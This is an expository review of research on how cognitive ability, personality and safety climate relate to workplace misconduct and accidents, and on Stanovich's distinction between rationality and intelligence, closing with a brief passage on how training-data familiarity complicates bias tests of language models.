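An experiment by Corgnet and colleagues avoided the problem of detection by using software to log how long students spent on the internet. The students were paid to do sums on a computer and could switch to the internet whenever they liked. On average, they spent about 10% of their time browsing. Conventional measures of ability did not predict who browsed more, but a three-question test of resisting tempting wrong answers did. This is some evidence that ability has little effect on conduct when all of the conduct is recorded.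 The evidence is limited because the rules allowed browsing and because students at one university probably differ less in ability than the general population.

The detection explanation and the different-acts explanation could both be true, and the existing studies can't separate them. Separating them would require comparing workers' and supervisors' reports of the same act, such as theft. Self-reports may also hide a real benefit of ability, for example if less able workers are less frank or forget more of what they did. But if either explanation is even partly right, supervisors' reports and official records exaggerate how much better people with higher ability behave.

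### Ability and personality together

Harris proposed a different way to reconcile the inhibition hypothesis with the near-zero average. If ability works by helping people resist temptation, it should matter mainly among people who are often tempted. Its average effect across a workforce of mostly dependable people would then be close to zero.

Harris tested this in two samples of 1,412 and 1,241 full-time American workers, recruited through an online marketplace for small tasks. They solved reasoning puzzles, filled in personality questionnaires and reported how often they did things that harm their employer or colleagues. She combined conscientiousness (being organised and self-disciplined), agreeableness and emotional stability into a single score called stability. People with low scores tend to act on impulse.

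An interaction means that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. In a regression, a product term represents it:

**misconduct = b₀ + b₁ × ability + b₂ × stability + b₃ × (ability × stability)**

If we measure each variable in standard deviations from its average, one extra standard deviation of ability changes predicted misconduct by b₁ + b₃ × stability. Without the product term, ability would have the same effect for everyone.

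In Harris's second sample, b₁ was −0.14, b₂ was −0.41 and b₃ was +0.13. For an impulsive person with a stability score of −1, an extra standard deviation of ability therefore changes predicted misconduct by −0.14 − 0.13 = −0.27. For a dependable person with a score of +1, the change is −0.14 + 0.13 = −0.01. Predicted misconduct for four kinds of people, leaving out a constant that is the same for all of them, is as follows:

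| | Ability −1 | Ability +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stability −1 | +0.68 | +0.14 |
| Stability +1 | −0.40 | −0.42 |

(Harris's equation also contained squared terms. They add the same amount to all four cells, so they don't affect the comparison.)

Among impulsive people, those with higher cognitive ability report 0.54 standard deviations less misconduct, while ability makes almost no difference among dependable people. Personality therefore predicts misconduct more strongly among less able people. The gap between impulsive and dependable people is 1.08 standard deviations where ability is low and 0.56 where it is high.

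This could explain why ability predicts crime better than it predicts misconduct at work. Studies of crime often use adolescents, who have less self-control than adults, while employers tend to avoid hiring very impulsive people or soon lose them. The equation implies a clear link between ability and misconduct in a group with an average stability score of −1, but almost none in a group with an average of +1. The police study fits this explanation less well, because Dilchert and colleagues found a strong link even though police forces presumably screen recruits for character.

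*Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability on Counterproductive Work Behavior* (Harris and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the two samples. The product term was statistically significant in both, at 0.07 in the first and 0.14 in the second. But the pattern was less consistent for acts against the organisation, such as theft and slacking. In the first sample, ability did not reduce these acts among impulsive people, and among very dependable people, those with higher ability reported slightly more of them. The researchers suggest that people with higher ability may use long breaks to manage stress, though the second sample did not replicate the result.

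The closest evidence on hazards is *The moderation of conscientiousness by cognitive ability when predicting workplace safety behavior* (Postlethwaite, Robbins and colleagues, 2009), a field study of 219 people. Ability was most strongly related to safety behaviour among people low in conscientiousness, as Harris's hypothesis predicts. A 2007 study of boys' aggression found a pattern closer to the opposite, in which verbal intelligence mattered more among boys who were good at regulating themselves.

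The interaction is small. In Harris's original analysis, adding it to the model raised the share of variation in misconduct explained from 16.6% to 17.0% in the first sample and from 27.6% to 29.0% in the second. It could also be partly an artifact of the scale. Most respondents reported little misconduct, and someone who already answers "never" to nearly every question can't give a lower answer. Ability would then appear to have no effect among dependable people even if it restrained everyone. Harris used a scoring method that reduces the risk of false interactions but may not eliminate it.

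Careless answers may also have affected the results, particularly in the second sample. A person who clicks at random will fail the puzzles, get a middling personality score and report far more misconduct than most honest respondents. Harris removed people who failed attention checks, but some careless respondents probably got through. In the second sample, people with middling agreeableness reported the most misconduct, which is what random clicking would produce. The first sample does not have this pattern, and its interaction is only about half as large.

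A more direct test did support the foresight explanation. In the second sample, Harris also measured impulsivity and found that it predicted misconduct less strongly among more able people. Ability did not change how strongly low stability was associated with impulsivity. We would expect both results if more able people have the same impulses but act on them less often, although a single survey can't establish causation.

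Ability doesn't substitute for dependability in any of these results. In the equation for the second sample, a more dependable person reports less misconduct than an equally able but more impulsive one, unless their ability is more than about three standard deviations above average, a level roughly one person in 700 exceeds.

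## Personality, safety knowledge and safety climate

Harris's stability score combined conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability. These are three of the five traits in the five-factor model, the description of personality that psychologists use most. Everyone has some score on each trait. Agreeable people are kind, trusting and cooperative. People with low emotional stability, which psychologists call neuroticism, are tense, anxious and moody. The other two traits are extraversion (being talkative, assertive and energetic) and openness (imagination and curiosity).

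Clarke and Robertson (2005), in *A meta-analytic review of the Big Five personality factors and accident involvement*, pooled studies of accidents at work and elsewhere. Low conscientiousness had a corrected correlation of 0.27 with accidents, and low agreeableness 0.26. Extraversion predicted traffic accidents but not accidents at work. In *An Examination of the Role of Personality in Work Accidents Using Meta-analysis* (2008), they looked only at work accidents. The effects of most traits varied a lot with the situation, and only low agreeableness predicted accidents consistently.

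Beus, Dhanani and McCord (2015), in *A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety*, found that agreeableness explained more of the variation in safety-related behaviour than any other trait. Agreeable and conscientious people behaved more safely, extraverted and neurotic people behaved less safely, and openness made no difference. Among narrower traits, anger, impulsiveness and sensation seeking were associated with unsafe behaviour. One plausible reason agreeableness matters is that much of safety at work consists of following procedures that other people wrote and watching out for colleagues. Consistent with this, Landay, Wood and colleagues (2020) found in company accident records that more empathetic truck drivers had fewer accidents.

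Clever people don't seem to be more agreeable or conscientious, so these findings add to the evidence on ability. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* summarises research in which only openness and neuroticism have systematic links with high cognitive ability. Intelligence correlates at about 0.25 to 0.33 with openness, the one trait that made no difference to safe behaviour, and at −0.10 to −0.15 with neuroticism. An employer who hires for intelligence should therefore not expect more considerate or dependable workers as a result.

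Beus, Dhanani and McCord also compared personality with safety climate, which is workers' shared view of how much their organisation puts safety first. Workers form this view largely from what their managers reward and punish. If a manager expects them to meet every deadline regardless of the risk, they will conclude that safety comes second, even if the official policy is safety first. Perceptions of safety climate accounted for most of the explained variation in safety-related behaviour, but personality accounted for a substantial separate share.

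### From traits and climate to accidents

Christian and colleagues proposed a model of how personality and safety climate lead to accidents, and tested it on 90 studies of safety at work, excluding driving. In the model, personality and climate affect whether people know how to do the job safely (safety knowledge) and whether they are willing to make the effort (safety motivation). Knowledge and motivation determine how safely people behave, which affects whether they have accidents.

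An electrician who has to replace a switch knows that she should cut the power and test the wires first. Whether she spends ten minutes on this depends on her motivation, which will probably be stronger if she is conscientious and her foreman doesn't complain about the delay. If she skips the test, she gets a shock only if the wires happen to be live.

Safe behaviour in these studies includes compliance, such as wearing the required equipment, and participation, such as volunteering to report a hazard or help a colleague. The table gives the main corrected correlations. It omits agreeableness because Christian and colleagues found too few studies of it.

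| | Safe behaviour | Accidents and injuries | Basis of the accident figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | 0.61 | −0.11 (not significant) | 3 samples, 461 people |
| Safety motivation | 0.57 | −0.20 | 2 samples, 911 people |
| Conscientiousness | 0.18 | −0.26 | 4 samples, 852 people |
| Belief that one controls events | 0.35 | −0.26 | 4 samples, 2,446 people |
| Safety climate, as individuals see it | 0.49 | −0.14 | 27 samples, 27,639 people |
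| Safety climate, shared by a group | 0.51 | −0.39 | 13 samples, 421 groups |

Christian and colleagues then used path analysis to estimate all the links in the model together. In their final model, a worker whose safety knowledge is one standard deviation higher behaves 0.41 standard deviations more safely. The figure for motivation is 0.52, of which 0.23 comes from motivated workers knowing more. Climate has a total effect of 0.33 on behaviour, and conscientiousness only 0.09.

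The model fits the data acceptably, but this is weaker support than it sounds. An earlier version fitted much less well, and the researchers added the link from motivation to knowledge after seeing the results. They also had to take two of the fifteen correlations from research on other subjects, and one of these was an assumption that conscientiousness is unrelated to safety knowledge. Only 12 of the 90 studies followed workers over time. Most of the rest measured everything at once, so they can't show that motivation leads to safe behaviour rather than the reverse.

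### Knowing how to work safely

Of the measures in the table, safety knowledge is the closest to capability, since it concerns whether a worker could do the job safely. It is the best predictor of safe behaviour but the worst predictor of accidents. Conscientiousness predicts accidents better than knowledge does, even though it is the worst predictor of safe behaviour.

This is poor evidence that knowing what to do prevents few accidents unless a worker also has the habit of doing it. One problem is that the 0.61 is probably too high. In eight of the nine samples behind it, workers rated both their own knowledge and their own behaviour, and someone who likes to think of himself as a careful worker will rate himself highly on both. The exception was a study of hazardous waste workers that took knowledge from records and behaviour from supervisors' ratings.

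Another problem is that we should expect a weak correlation between knowledge and accidents even if knowledge works exactly as the model assumes. If a factor affects accidents only through behaviour, and nothing else connects it with them, then:

**correlation of factor with accidents = correlation of factor with behaviour × correlation of behaviour with accidents**

Safe behaviour itself has a corrected correlation of only −0.31 with accidents, so the formula gives 0.61 × −0.31, or −0.19, for knowledge. The actual estimate is −0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.12 that includes −0.19, zero and the figure for conscientiousness. So the data don't show that knowledge fails to prevent accidents, or even that it prevents fewer of them than conscientiousness does. The gap of 0.15 between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.13, so chance could easily have produced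 it.

Even the −0.31 is shaky. It comes from six samples with very different results, and when researchers measured compliance and participation separately, each correlated with accidents only about half as strongly (−0.14 and −0.15). If the figure for behaviour is −0.15, the formula predicts −0.09 for knowledge, very close to what the studies found.

The formula also works well for motivation, where it gives −0.18 against an estimate of −0.20, and for climate as individuals see it, where it gives −0.15 against −0.14. It fails for conscientiousness, where it gives a correlation with accidents of 0.18 × −0.31, or about −0.06, against an estimate of −0.26. At least in these samples, conscientious workers report far fewer accidents than their reported behaviour would predict. However, Beus, Dhanani and McCord found support for the idea that personality affects accidents through behaviour, so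 the gap may be an artefact of the small set of studies that Christian and colleagues had.

A likely explanation is how the studies measured the two things. Questionnaires about safe behaviour mostly cover deliberate acts, such as wearing a helmet or reporting a hazard, so they pick up violations better than slips and lapses. But Christian and colleagues counted a tendency to everyday mental lapses, such as forgetting what one was about to do, as a sign of low conscientiousness. If some of the "unconscientious" workers were just absent-minded, they would have more accidents without breaking more rules. The −0.26 would then partly reflect errors and would not be a measure of how much motives matter.

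Workers also reported their own accidents in all four samples used for the −0.26 correlation and all three used for the safety knowledge correlation. Differences in how frankly they answered could therefore inflate both correlations, as with the drivers' questionnaires.

There is some independent reason to think that gains in knowledge lead to much smaller gains in safety. *How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?*, a meta-analysis of safety training by Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues (2025), found an effect of 1.18 standard deviations on learning but only 0.26 on indicators of safety.

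### Individual and shared safety climate

Group safety climate has the strongest correlation with accidents in the table (−0.39). Researchers score a group by averaging its members' answers or by asking someone, such as a supervisor, to rate the whole group. They then compare that score with the group's accidents, so each group counts as one case.

This figure is for groups, so comparing it with the −0.26 for conscientiousness doesn't show that climate matters more. Among individuals, the correlation between climate and accidents is only −0.14. Part of the difference between the group and individual correlations may be real, since a view shared by a whole crew probably affects their behaviour more than one person's private impression. But group correlations would be larger even if climate had the same effect, because luck averages out over a group as it does over a longer period.

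The formula for the highest possible correlation with accidents, σ ÷ √(μ + σ²), shows how large this effect can be. In the earlier example, people averaged 0.1 accidents a year with a standard deviation of 0.05 in their true rates, and a perfect measure of those rates correlated at only 0.16 with one year's accidents. Suppose these people work in groups of 20 whose members share the same true rate. Each group then averages 2 accidents a year, with a standard deviation of 1 in the groups' expected totals, so a perfect measure would correlate at 1 ÷ √3, or 0.58, with a group's accidents in one year.

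Suppose everyone in a group gives the same answers about its safety climate, and these answers correlate at −0.60 with the true rate. The correlation with accidents would then be about −0.09 for individuals and −0.35 for groups. In the meta-analysis, the uncorrected correlations were −0.11 and −0.34. The example's inputs are invented, so the close match is partly luck, but it shows that averaging could produce the whole gap between the individual and group correlations.

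Self-reporting is less of a worry for climate than for knowledge. Christian and colleagues found that climate correlated more strongly with accidents in official records than with those workers reported, the opposite of what we would expect if self-reporting had inflated the results. Among individuals, the corrected correlation was −0.20 with recorded accidents and −0.13 with reported ones. Among groups, the figures were −0.42 and −0.21, though the −0.21 comes from only two samples. They could not make a similar check for behaviour, because 30 of their 31 samples on individual climate and behaviour relied on workers' own accounts. In the remaining sample, observers rated 540 packaging workers, and the correlation was 0.88, which is too high to be typical.

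Official records are also incomplete. A US government audit suggested that as many as two thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear punishment or losing a bonus. Such fears are presumably more common where the safety climate is poor, so records would make the worst workplaces look safer than they are and understate the link between climate and injuries.

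The direction of cause and effect is harder to settle. A crew that has just seen a colleague break an arm may well decide that its managers don't care about safety. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated studies that measured climate first from studies that counted injuries first. Group climate had a corrected correlation of −0.24 with later injuries (11 samples), and earlier injuries had a slightly stronger correlation of −0.29 with later climate (10 samples). With only a few hundred groups in each set, the difference between the two figures means little. But both are clearly weaker than the −0.39, and they suggest that injuries shape opinions about safety at least as much as those opinions predict injuries.

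The researchers also estimated that the true correlation between climate and later injuries could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18, depending on the workplace. The link was weaker in studies that counted injuries over a longer time, whereas chance alone would lead us to expect a stronger link in those studies. The climate probably changes after researchers measure it, for example when a new manager arrives.

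Personality may also affect safety indirectly, by shaping the climate. He, Wang and Payne (2019) argue in *How is safety climate formed?* that organisations attract, select and keep certain kinds of people. If a company mostly employs conscientious workers, they will tend to follow procedures and correct one another's unsafe behaviour, and newcomers will come to see this as normal. A statistical comparison that attributes the whole effect to climate will then underestimate the effect of personality. However, across the 136 studies that He and colleagues pooled, relationships between people at work predicted climate most strongly, followed by the general organisational climate and leadership. *Impact of leadership styles on safety performance in risky workplaces* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a newer meta-analysis of 102 studies, links 13 styles of leadership with better safety performance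 and four with worse.

Few good experiments have tested whether changing the safety climate prevents accidents. The review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* includes 11 studies of attempts to improve climate and safety norms, only two of them randomised trials. It concludes that measures directed at individual workers appear to have little or no effect on accidents. The evidence for most of these measures is thin, but there is moderate evidence that individual feedback and coaching have no effect.

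### Comparing these figures with those for ability

Conscientiousness has a correlation of −0.26 with accidents at work, while the hazard ratio for Swedish conscripts corresponds to a correlation of about −0.06 between test scores and hospital admission. These correlations involve different outcomes, so they do not show that character matters four times as much as ability.

That conclusion would be unjustified because the two figures are not directly comparable. The first is a corrected correlation and the second an observed one, but this explains little of the gap, since the observed correlation for conscientiousness is −0.22. The bigger difference is in the outcomes measured. The accident studies mostly asked workers about any accident they could remember having at work, which might include a cut finger. The Swedish study counted only hospital admissions, but from any part of life and over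 decades, so the largest possible correlation differs between the two.

The people studied also differ. The Swedish conscripts' scores covered nearly the full range of ability, while workers in a single job are more alike because schools and employers have already sorted them. A narrower range of scores weakens any correlation. If ability correlates at −0.30 with accidents in the whole population, but a workforce has only half the usual spread in ability, the correlation among those workers falls to about −0.16. Sorting may narrow the range of ability more than the range of conscientiousness, since a school certificate is easier to check than a person's character. Christian and colleagues corrected their main figures for unreliable measurement but not for narrow ranges.

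The meta-analysis also did not include cognitive ability among its predictors, so it offers no comparison between ability and the others. Even a study that measured ability and the other predictors in the same workers might not give a single answer, because ability seems to matter more among less conscientious people.

The Swedish conscripts whom psychologists interviewed still provide the best comparison, because character and ability were measured in the same men and compared against the same outcome. Ratings of their character predicted fatal injury almost as well as their test scores did. Ratings from one short interview are usually noisier than test scores, so a better measure of character might have predicted the deaths at least as well as ability did.

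## Tests of rationality and how far they differ from intelligence

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has long argued that intelligence tests leave out much of good judgement. Critics of IQ tests usually complain that the tests ignore qualities such as empathy and motivation. Stanovich and West (2014), in *What intelligence tests miss*, think this complaint concedes too much, because it assumes that the tests cover thinking itself. IQ tests contain vocabulary questions and puzzles, but nothing that checks whether someone weighs evidence fairly or chooses sensibly between two gambles.

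Stanovich calls the missing quality rationality, by which he means forming beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing actions that serve one's goals. Psychologists measure it mainly with problems derived from the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who showed in the 1970s that people make predictable errors, called biases, when they judge probabilities and make choices.

Rationality in this sense should protect people from misjudgements, but it doesn't improve their goals. A burglar who finds out when the owners are away is more rational than one who doesn't. So if rationality makes people safer, it probably does so mostly by preventing errors rather than violations.

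### Three levels of thinking

Stanovich explains the gap between intelligence and rationality by dividing the mind into three levels, described in detail in Evans and Stanovich's *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013). The autonomous mind consists of fast processes that start automatically when triggered, such as recognising a face or, in an experienced driver, braking at a red light. The algorithmic mind can suppress an automatic response and work out a better one. To do so, it must hold an imagined situation in mind without confusing it with the real one, and intelligence tests measure how well someone can do this.

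The reflective mind consists of the goals and habits that determine whether a person uses that capacity. Psychologists call these habits thinking dispositions. They include gathering information before making up one's mind and thinking about future consequences before acting.

A famous problem shows how the levels interact. Together, a bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat is $1.00 dearer than the ball. What is the price of the ball? Most people immediately think of 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so:

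**x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, which gives x = 0.05**

The ball costs 5 cents, but a person can get this wrong in several ways. The autonomous mind suggests 10 cents because $1.10 splits easily into a dollar and ten cents. The person gives that answer unless the reflective mind prompts a check. Even with a check, the algorithmic mind has to hold both conditions in memory while solving for the price, and the person may lose track halfway.

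Many students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard wrongly answered 10 cents when the psychologist Shane Frederick gave them the bat-and-ball problem. The algebra is easy, so capable people who get it wrong most likely didn't check their answer. The problem comes from Frederick's three-question Cognitive Reflection Test, which predicted which students browsed the internet in the experiment by Corgnet and colleagues. Some researchers think the test mostly measures skill with numbers, which would make it a weaker measure of whether people check their answers.

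People can also fail because they lack a piece of knowledge. Stanovich and West give the example of a virus that infects 1 person in 1,000. A test for it detects every infection, but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If a randomly chosen person tests positive, how likely is it that they have the virus? The most common answer is 95%. The correct answer comes from Bayes' rule, which divides the probability of a true positive by the probability of any positive:

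**(0.001 × 1) ÷ (0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.02**

If one in 1,000 people is infected and a test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, about 50 healthy people test positive for each infected person, so a positive result means only about a 2% chance of infection. Someone who has never learned that a disease's rarity matters may think hard and still answer 95%.

Automatic responses can be as good as deliberate ones. Evans and Stanovich expect them to work well where a person has practised with reliable cues, and badly where the cues are misleading or arranged by others to exploit quick reactions, as in advertising. More able people also seem to have better intuitions. In a 2018 study by Thompson and colleagues, they gave more correct answers to reasoning problems even when they answered intuitively, perhaps because practice had made the correct method automatic.

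Some psychologists reject the division between automatic and deliberate thinking. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argue that both follow rules, so one kind of process can explain the results. Evans and Stanovich reply with experiments in which people judge arguments under time pressure or while remembering something else. These burdens make people more likely to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. We would expect this if the burdens disabled deliberate thinking and left people to rely on automatic responses. If the burdens only made the task harder, people would guess more instead.

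### Which biases become rarer with ability

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. In experiments that Evans and colleagues published in 1983, 71% of people accepted this argument: nothing addictive is cheap, some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form that concluded that some millionaires are not rich.

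Evans and Stanovich report that in a 2010 experiment, more able people resisted belief bias better only when the instructions specifically told them to reason logically. The three-level account predicts this result, since the instruction tells people when to override their first response, which is otherwise the job of the reflective mind.

Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, tested a much longer list of biases. In seven studies, they found that many of the best-known biases did not correlate with cognitive ability. In a further experiment, they found four biases that were less common among more able people. The table gives these four and some of the others, with an example of each.

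| Bias | Example | Less common among more able people? |
|---|---|---|
| Belief bias | Accepting a faulty argument because its conclusion is true | Yes |
| Denominator neglect | Preferring 8 chances in 100 to 1 chance in 10 | Yes |
| Probability matching | Betting on red 70% of the time because red comes up 70% of the time | Yes |
| Matching bias | Testing a rule only on the cases it mentions | Yes |
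| Myside bias | Judging evidence more leniently when it supports one's own view | No |
| Framing | Preferring a treatment with 90% survival to one with 10% mortality | No |
| Anchoring | Letting an arbitrary number influence an estimate | No |
| Sunk-cost effect | Continuing a failing project because of the money already spent | No |
| Omission bias | Treating harm from acting as worse than equal harm from doing nothing | No |

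Probability matching shows why ability helps with some of these problems. If red comes up 70% of the time and black 30%, someone who always bets on red wins 70% of the time. Someone who matches the probabilities, betting on red 70% of the time and on black 30%, wins only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Anyone who does this calculation will see that always betting on red is better, and the problem is so obviously about odds that people are likely to think of doing it.

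Stanovich and West found that framing, anchoring and several other biases were largely independent of intelligence in studies where each person saw only one version of the problem. A patient who hears only that a treatment has a 90% survival rate, for example, has no reason to wonder how they would have reacted to 10% mortality.

How researchers present a problem can affect whether ability appears to matter. In the best-known example of the conjunction fallacy, people read about Linda, who sounds like a feminist activist, and tend to judge her more likely to be "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than a bank teller. The first cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The 2008 list of biases unrelated to ability includes this one. But when *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues,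 2021) had people choose between the two statements in seven such problems, their scores correlated at 0.39 with Raven's matrices, a standard reasoning test made of visual patterns. People who see both statements together have a chance to notice the contradiction.

In *Cognitive abilities and behavioral biases*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz likewise found that people who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test committed the conjunction fallacy less often, but their scores made no difference to how strongly an anchor influenced them.

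Myside bias is the clearest example of a bias that ability doesn't reduce. In one experiment, students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other car in a crash, and 78.4% thought the United States should ban it. Other students read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, for which they were true, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. Students in the more able half of the sample were just as biased as the rest. On 15 other issues where students' circumstances or loyalties influenced their beliefs, such as smokers' views on second-hand smoke, the bias was never smaller in the more able group.

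Nearly all of this evidence comes from university students, who have a narrow range of ability, so a broader sample might show that ability reduces myside bias slightly. But several of these correlations were zero, and a narrow range doesn't normally reduce a substantial correlation that far.

Myside bias matters for safety because people are rarely reminded to think impartially when they assess real hazards. For example, an engineer who wants a launch to go ahead may have to judge whether a strange sensor reading comes from a fault in the sensor or in the rocket. A more able engineer can analyse the reading better, but she may also be better at coming up with reasons to dismiss it.

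### The Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking

In 2016 Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak published the first comprehensive test of rationality, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking (CART). It takes up to three hours and has 20 subtests, on topics such as probability, scientific reasoning, overconfidence, financial knowledge and belief in conspiracy theories. Questionnaires about thinking dispositions accompany the test but don't count towards the score. The test doesn't assess whether a person's goals are worth having.

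CART scores are closely related to intelligence. *notes on the rationality quotient toward a test of rational thinking* (2017), a reader's detailed summary of the book that introduced the test, gives the correlation with cognitive ability as 0.69 for the full version and 0.50 for a shorter one. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.69 means that about 74% of people in the top half for cognitive ability are also in the top half for rationality, compared with about 67% for a correlation of 0.50.

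The two correlations may differ mostly because of who was tested and how their ability was measured, rather than because of the length of the test. The 0.69 appears to come from 397 people recruited online, who also took a short verbal ability test, while the short version was taken by 372 university students, who reported their own scores on the SAT, the American college admissions test. If ability varied only 60% as much among the students as among the online group, that alone would reduce a correlation of 0.69 to 0.50.

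Either figure is high for a test of something that intelligence tests supposedly miss, and according to the summary, the book seems to put less emphasis on low correlations than Stanovich once did. The test's developers reply that reading comprehension also correlates at 0.6 to 0.7 with IQ, but psychologists still find it useful to identify people with dyslexia, who read much worse than their intelligence would suggest. Even with a strong correlation, some people can be much less rational than they are intelligent.

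A questionnaire about open-minded thinking, a disposition that includes willingness to look for evidence against one's own view, predicted performance on many CART subtests about as well as SAT scores did, and it predicted the total CART score better. This supports the idea that the reflective mind matters separately from ability. However, Burgoyne and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a measure of thinking dispositions explained only 3% of the variation in rationality beyond what SAT scores explained.

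The CART's questions reveal what they are testing. Anyone who has studied probability will recognise a question about base rates and apply Bayes' rule, but they may not do so when a doctor gives them a positive test result. The CART is meant to measure how people typically think, but much of it may measure how well they can think when they know that careful thought is required. This would make it resemble an intelligence test, and could explain much of the 0.69 correlation between the two.

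### Predicting bad outcomes

If rationality is worth measuring separately, it should predict something about people's lives that intelligence doesn't. In 2007 Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff tested this with a measure of decision-making competence, the ability to follow accepted principles for making good decisions. One task tests whether people will abandon an investment when they can't recover the money already spent. The researchers also asked people which bad outcomes their own decisions had led to.

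In a 2007 study, people with greater decision-making competence reported fewer bad outcomes, even after the researchers controlled for fluid intelligence. Burgoyne and colleagues, who summarise this work, also cite studies linking low competence to delinquency in adolescents and bankruptcy in adults. But competence overlaps heavily with intelligence, and its correlation with Raven's matrices in the 2007 study was 0.61. *Decision-making competence*, a later review, suggests that competence may also depend on motivation, emotional control and experience.

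Butler, Pentoney and Bong (2017), in *Predicting real-world outcomes*, gave 244 people an intelligence test and a critical thinking test, asked about negative events in their lives, and concluded that critical thinking was the better predictor of those events. The correlation with negative events was −0.330 for critical thinking and −0.264 for intelligence. Scores on the two tests correlated at 0.380.

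*Just another week in real-world science* (Brown and Ritchie, 2019) showed that these figures do not support the claim that critical thinking predicts better than intelligence. Butler and colleagues had found that adding critical thinking to a model that already contained intelligence improved its predictions, which shows only that critical thinking adds information. A direct comparison of the two correlations gives a p-value of 0.328, meaning that if the true correlations were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

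Brown and Ritchie also found that the published figures were inconsistent with one another. With two predictors, the correlations completely determine the regression coefficients. For critical thinking:

**coefficient = (−0.330 − (−0.264 × 0.380)) ÷ (1 − 0.380²) = −0.268**

The article reported −0.323. Heather Butler could not supply the data, and the output she sent instead did not match the article exactly either. The journal agreed only to correct a missing minus sign.

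If we take the published correlations at face value, intelligence alone explains about 7% of the variation in negative life events, and intelligence and critical thinking together explain about 13%. But people reported these events themselves, and presumably few were accidents or other physical hazards. Neither study provides good evidence that rational people cause less harm at work or on the roads.

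### How noisy tests exaggerate the difference

Unreliable tests can make two abilities look more separate than they are, because noise weakens the observed correlation between them. Many rationality tests are noisy because they contain only a few problems. Burgoyne and colleagues tested 331 people aged 18 to 35, about half of whom had attended college. To show how much noise matters, the table applies the standard correction for unreliability to three of their rationality tests, using a reliability of 0.81 for Raven's matrices.

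| Rationality test | Reliability | Observed correlation with Raven's matrices | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a person from stereotypes or base rates | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Conjunction fallacy | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Choosing cards that could disprove a rule | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The corrected correlation indicates a strong link between intelligence and respecting base rates, although the observed correlation is only 0.33. Stanovich and West give correlations of 0.20 to 0.35 for many reasoning tasks. They argue that even after correction, these leave room for large discrepancies between intelligence and rationality. They are right, but there is less room than the raw figures suggest.

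Measurement error also undermines claims that rationality predicts outcomes "beyond intelligence". Suppose a single ability determines scores on both an IQ test and a rationality test, each with a reliability of 0.7, and this ability correlates at −0.40 with bad outcomes. Each test would then correlate at about −0.33 with bad outcomes. In a regression that includes both tests, each would have a coefficient of about −0.20, because each helps correct for the other's measurement error. The rationality test would therefore appear to measure something beyond intelligence, even though it measures the same ability as the IQ test.

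Measurement noise can't fully explain the results of Butler and colleagues. If their two tests measured one ability, at least one would have to be extremely unreliable to produce a correlation of only 0.380. If the intelligence test had a reliability of 0.9, the critical thinking test would need a reliability of about 0.16, which would make it almost worthless. Noise is a more serious worry for decision-making competence, which correlates much more strongly with intelligence.

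Burgoyne and colleagues used latent variables, which represent what several tests have in common and so remove most of the noise specific to each test. They estimated general intelligence from ten tests and rationality from three. The two latent variables correlated at 0.54, so they shared about 29% of their variation. A model that treated intelligence and rationality as identical fitted the data much worse.

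The rationality tests still correlated with one another after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. This could reflect a distinct ability, but the researchers acknowledge that it could also result from the tests' similar format. The latent variable is also a narrow measure of rationality, because it is based on only three tests, two of them about probability.

A fourth rationality test produced such odd results that the researchers left it out. It used medical problems like the one about the virus and scored people by how far their answers were from the correct probability. People who did better on the intelligence tests did worse on this one. The scoring method may explain why. In one problem, the correct answer was 67%. Someone who understood the medical test's accuracy but ignored how rare the disease was would answer 99.5%, which is further from the correct answer than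 a blind guess of 50%. The scoring may therefore have favored people who understood less of the problem.

The strongest challenge to Stanovich comes from a twin study by the psychologist Timothy Bates. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports that rational decision-making was very closely tied to general intelligence, and that irrationality may be just another sign of lower intelligence. According to *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability*, Bates concluded that cognitive rationality is not a distinct ability. By contrast, *Intelligence and Rationality* (2019) argues that intelligence and rationality have different places in the mind, so researchers must study rationality in its own right.

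The two sides disagree less than it seems if they are talking about different kinds of test. When a problem has a correct answer and people know they should reason carefully, performance depends heavily on intelligence. The latent correlation of 0.54 may understate that dependence, since correcting for measurement error would raise the CART's observed correlation with the ability test from 0.69 to about 0.81 if both tests had a reliability of 0.85. But measurement error can't explain the findings on myside bias, because correcting a correlation of zero still gives zero. Stanovich's case is much stronger for biases that nothing in the situation prompts people to correct.

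### Testing language models for bias

Language models are harder to test with these problems because they may have learned the answers in training. The bat-and-ball problem, for example, appears in textbooks, articles and web pages, usually with an explanation of why the answer is 5 cents, so a model might give the right answer without doing the calculation.

Familiarity can also make a model look less rational than it is. If we change the problem so that the bat costs $1.00, instead of $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs 10 cents. A model that answers 5 cents has responded to the familiar wording and missed the change, even if it could easily solve the same problem about a kettle and a spoon. If we compare models using only famous problems, we could therefore mistake better memory of the training text for better judgement. New problems with unfamiliar wording would separate the two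 more reliably, provided that some have a tempting wrong answer and in others the obvious answer is correct.

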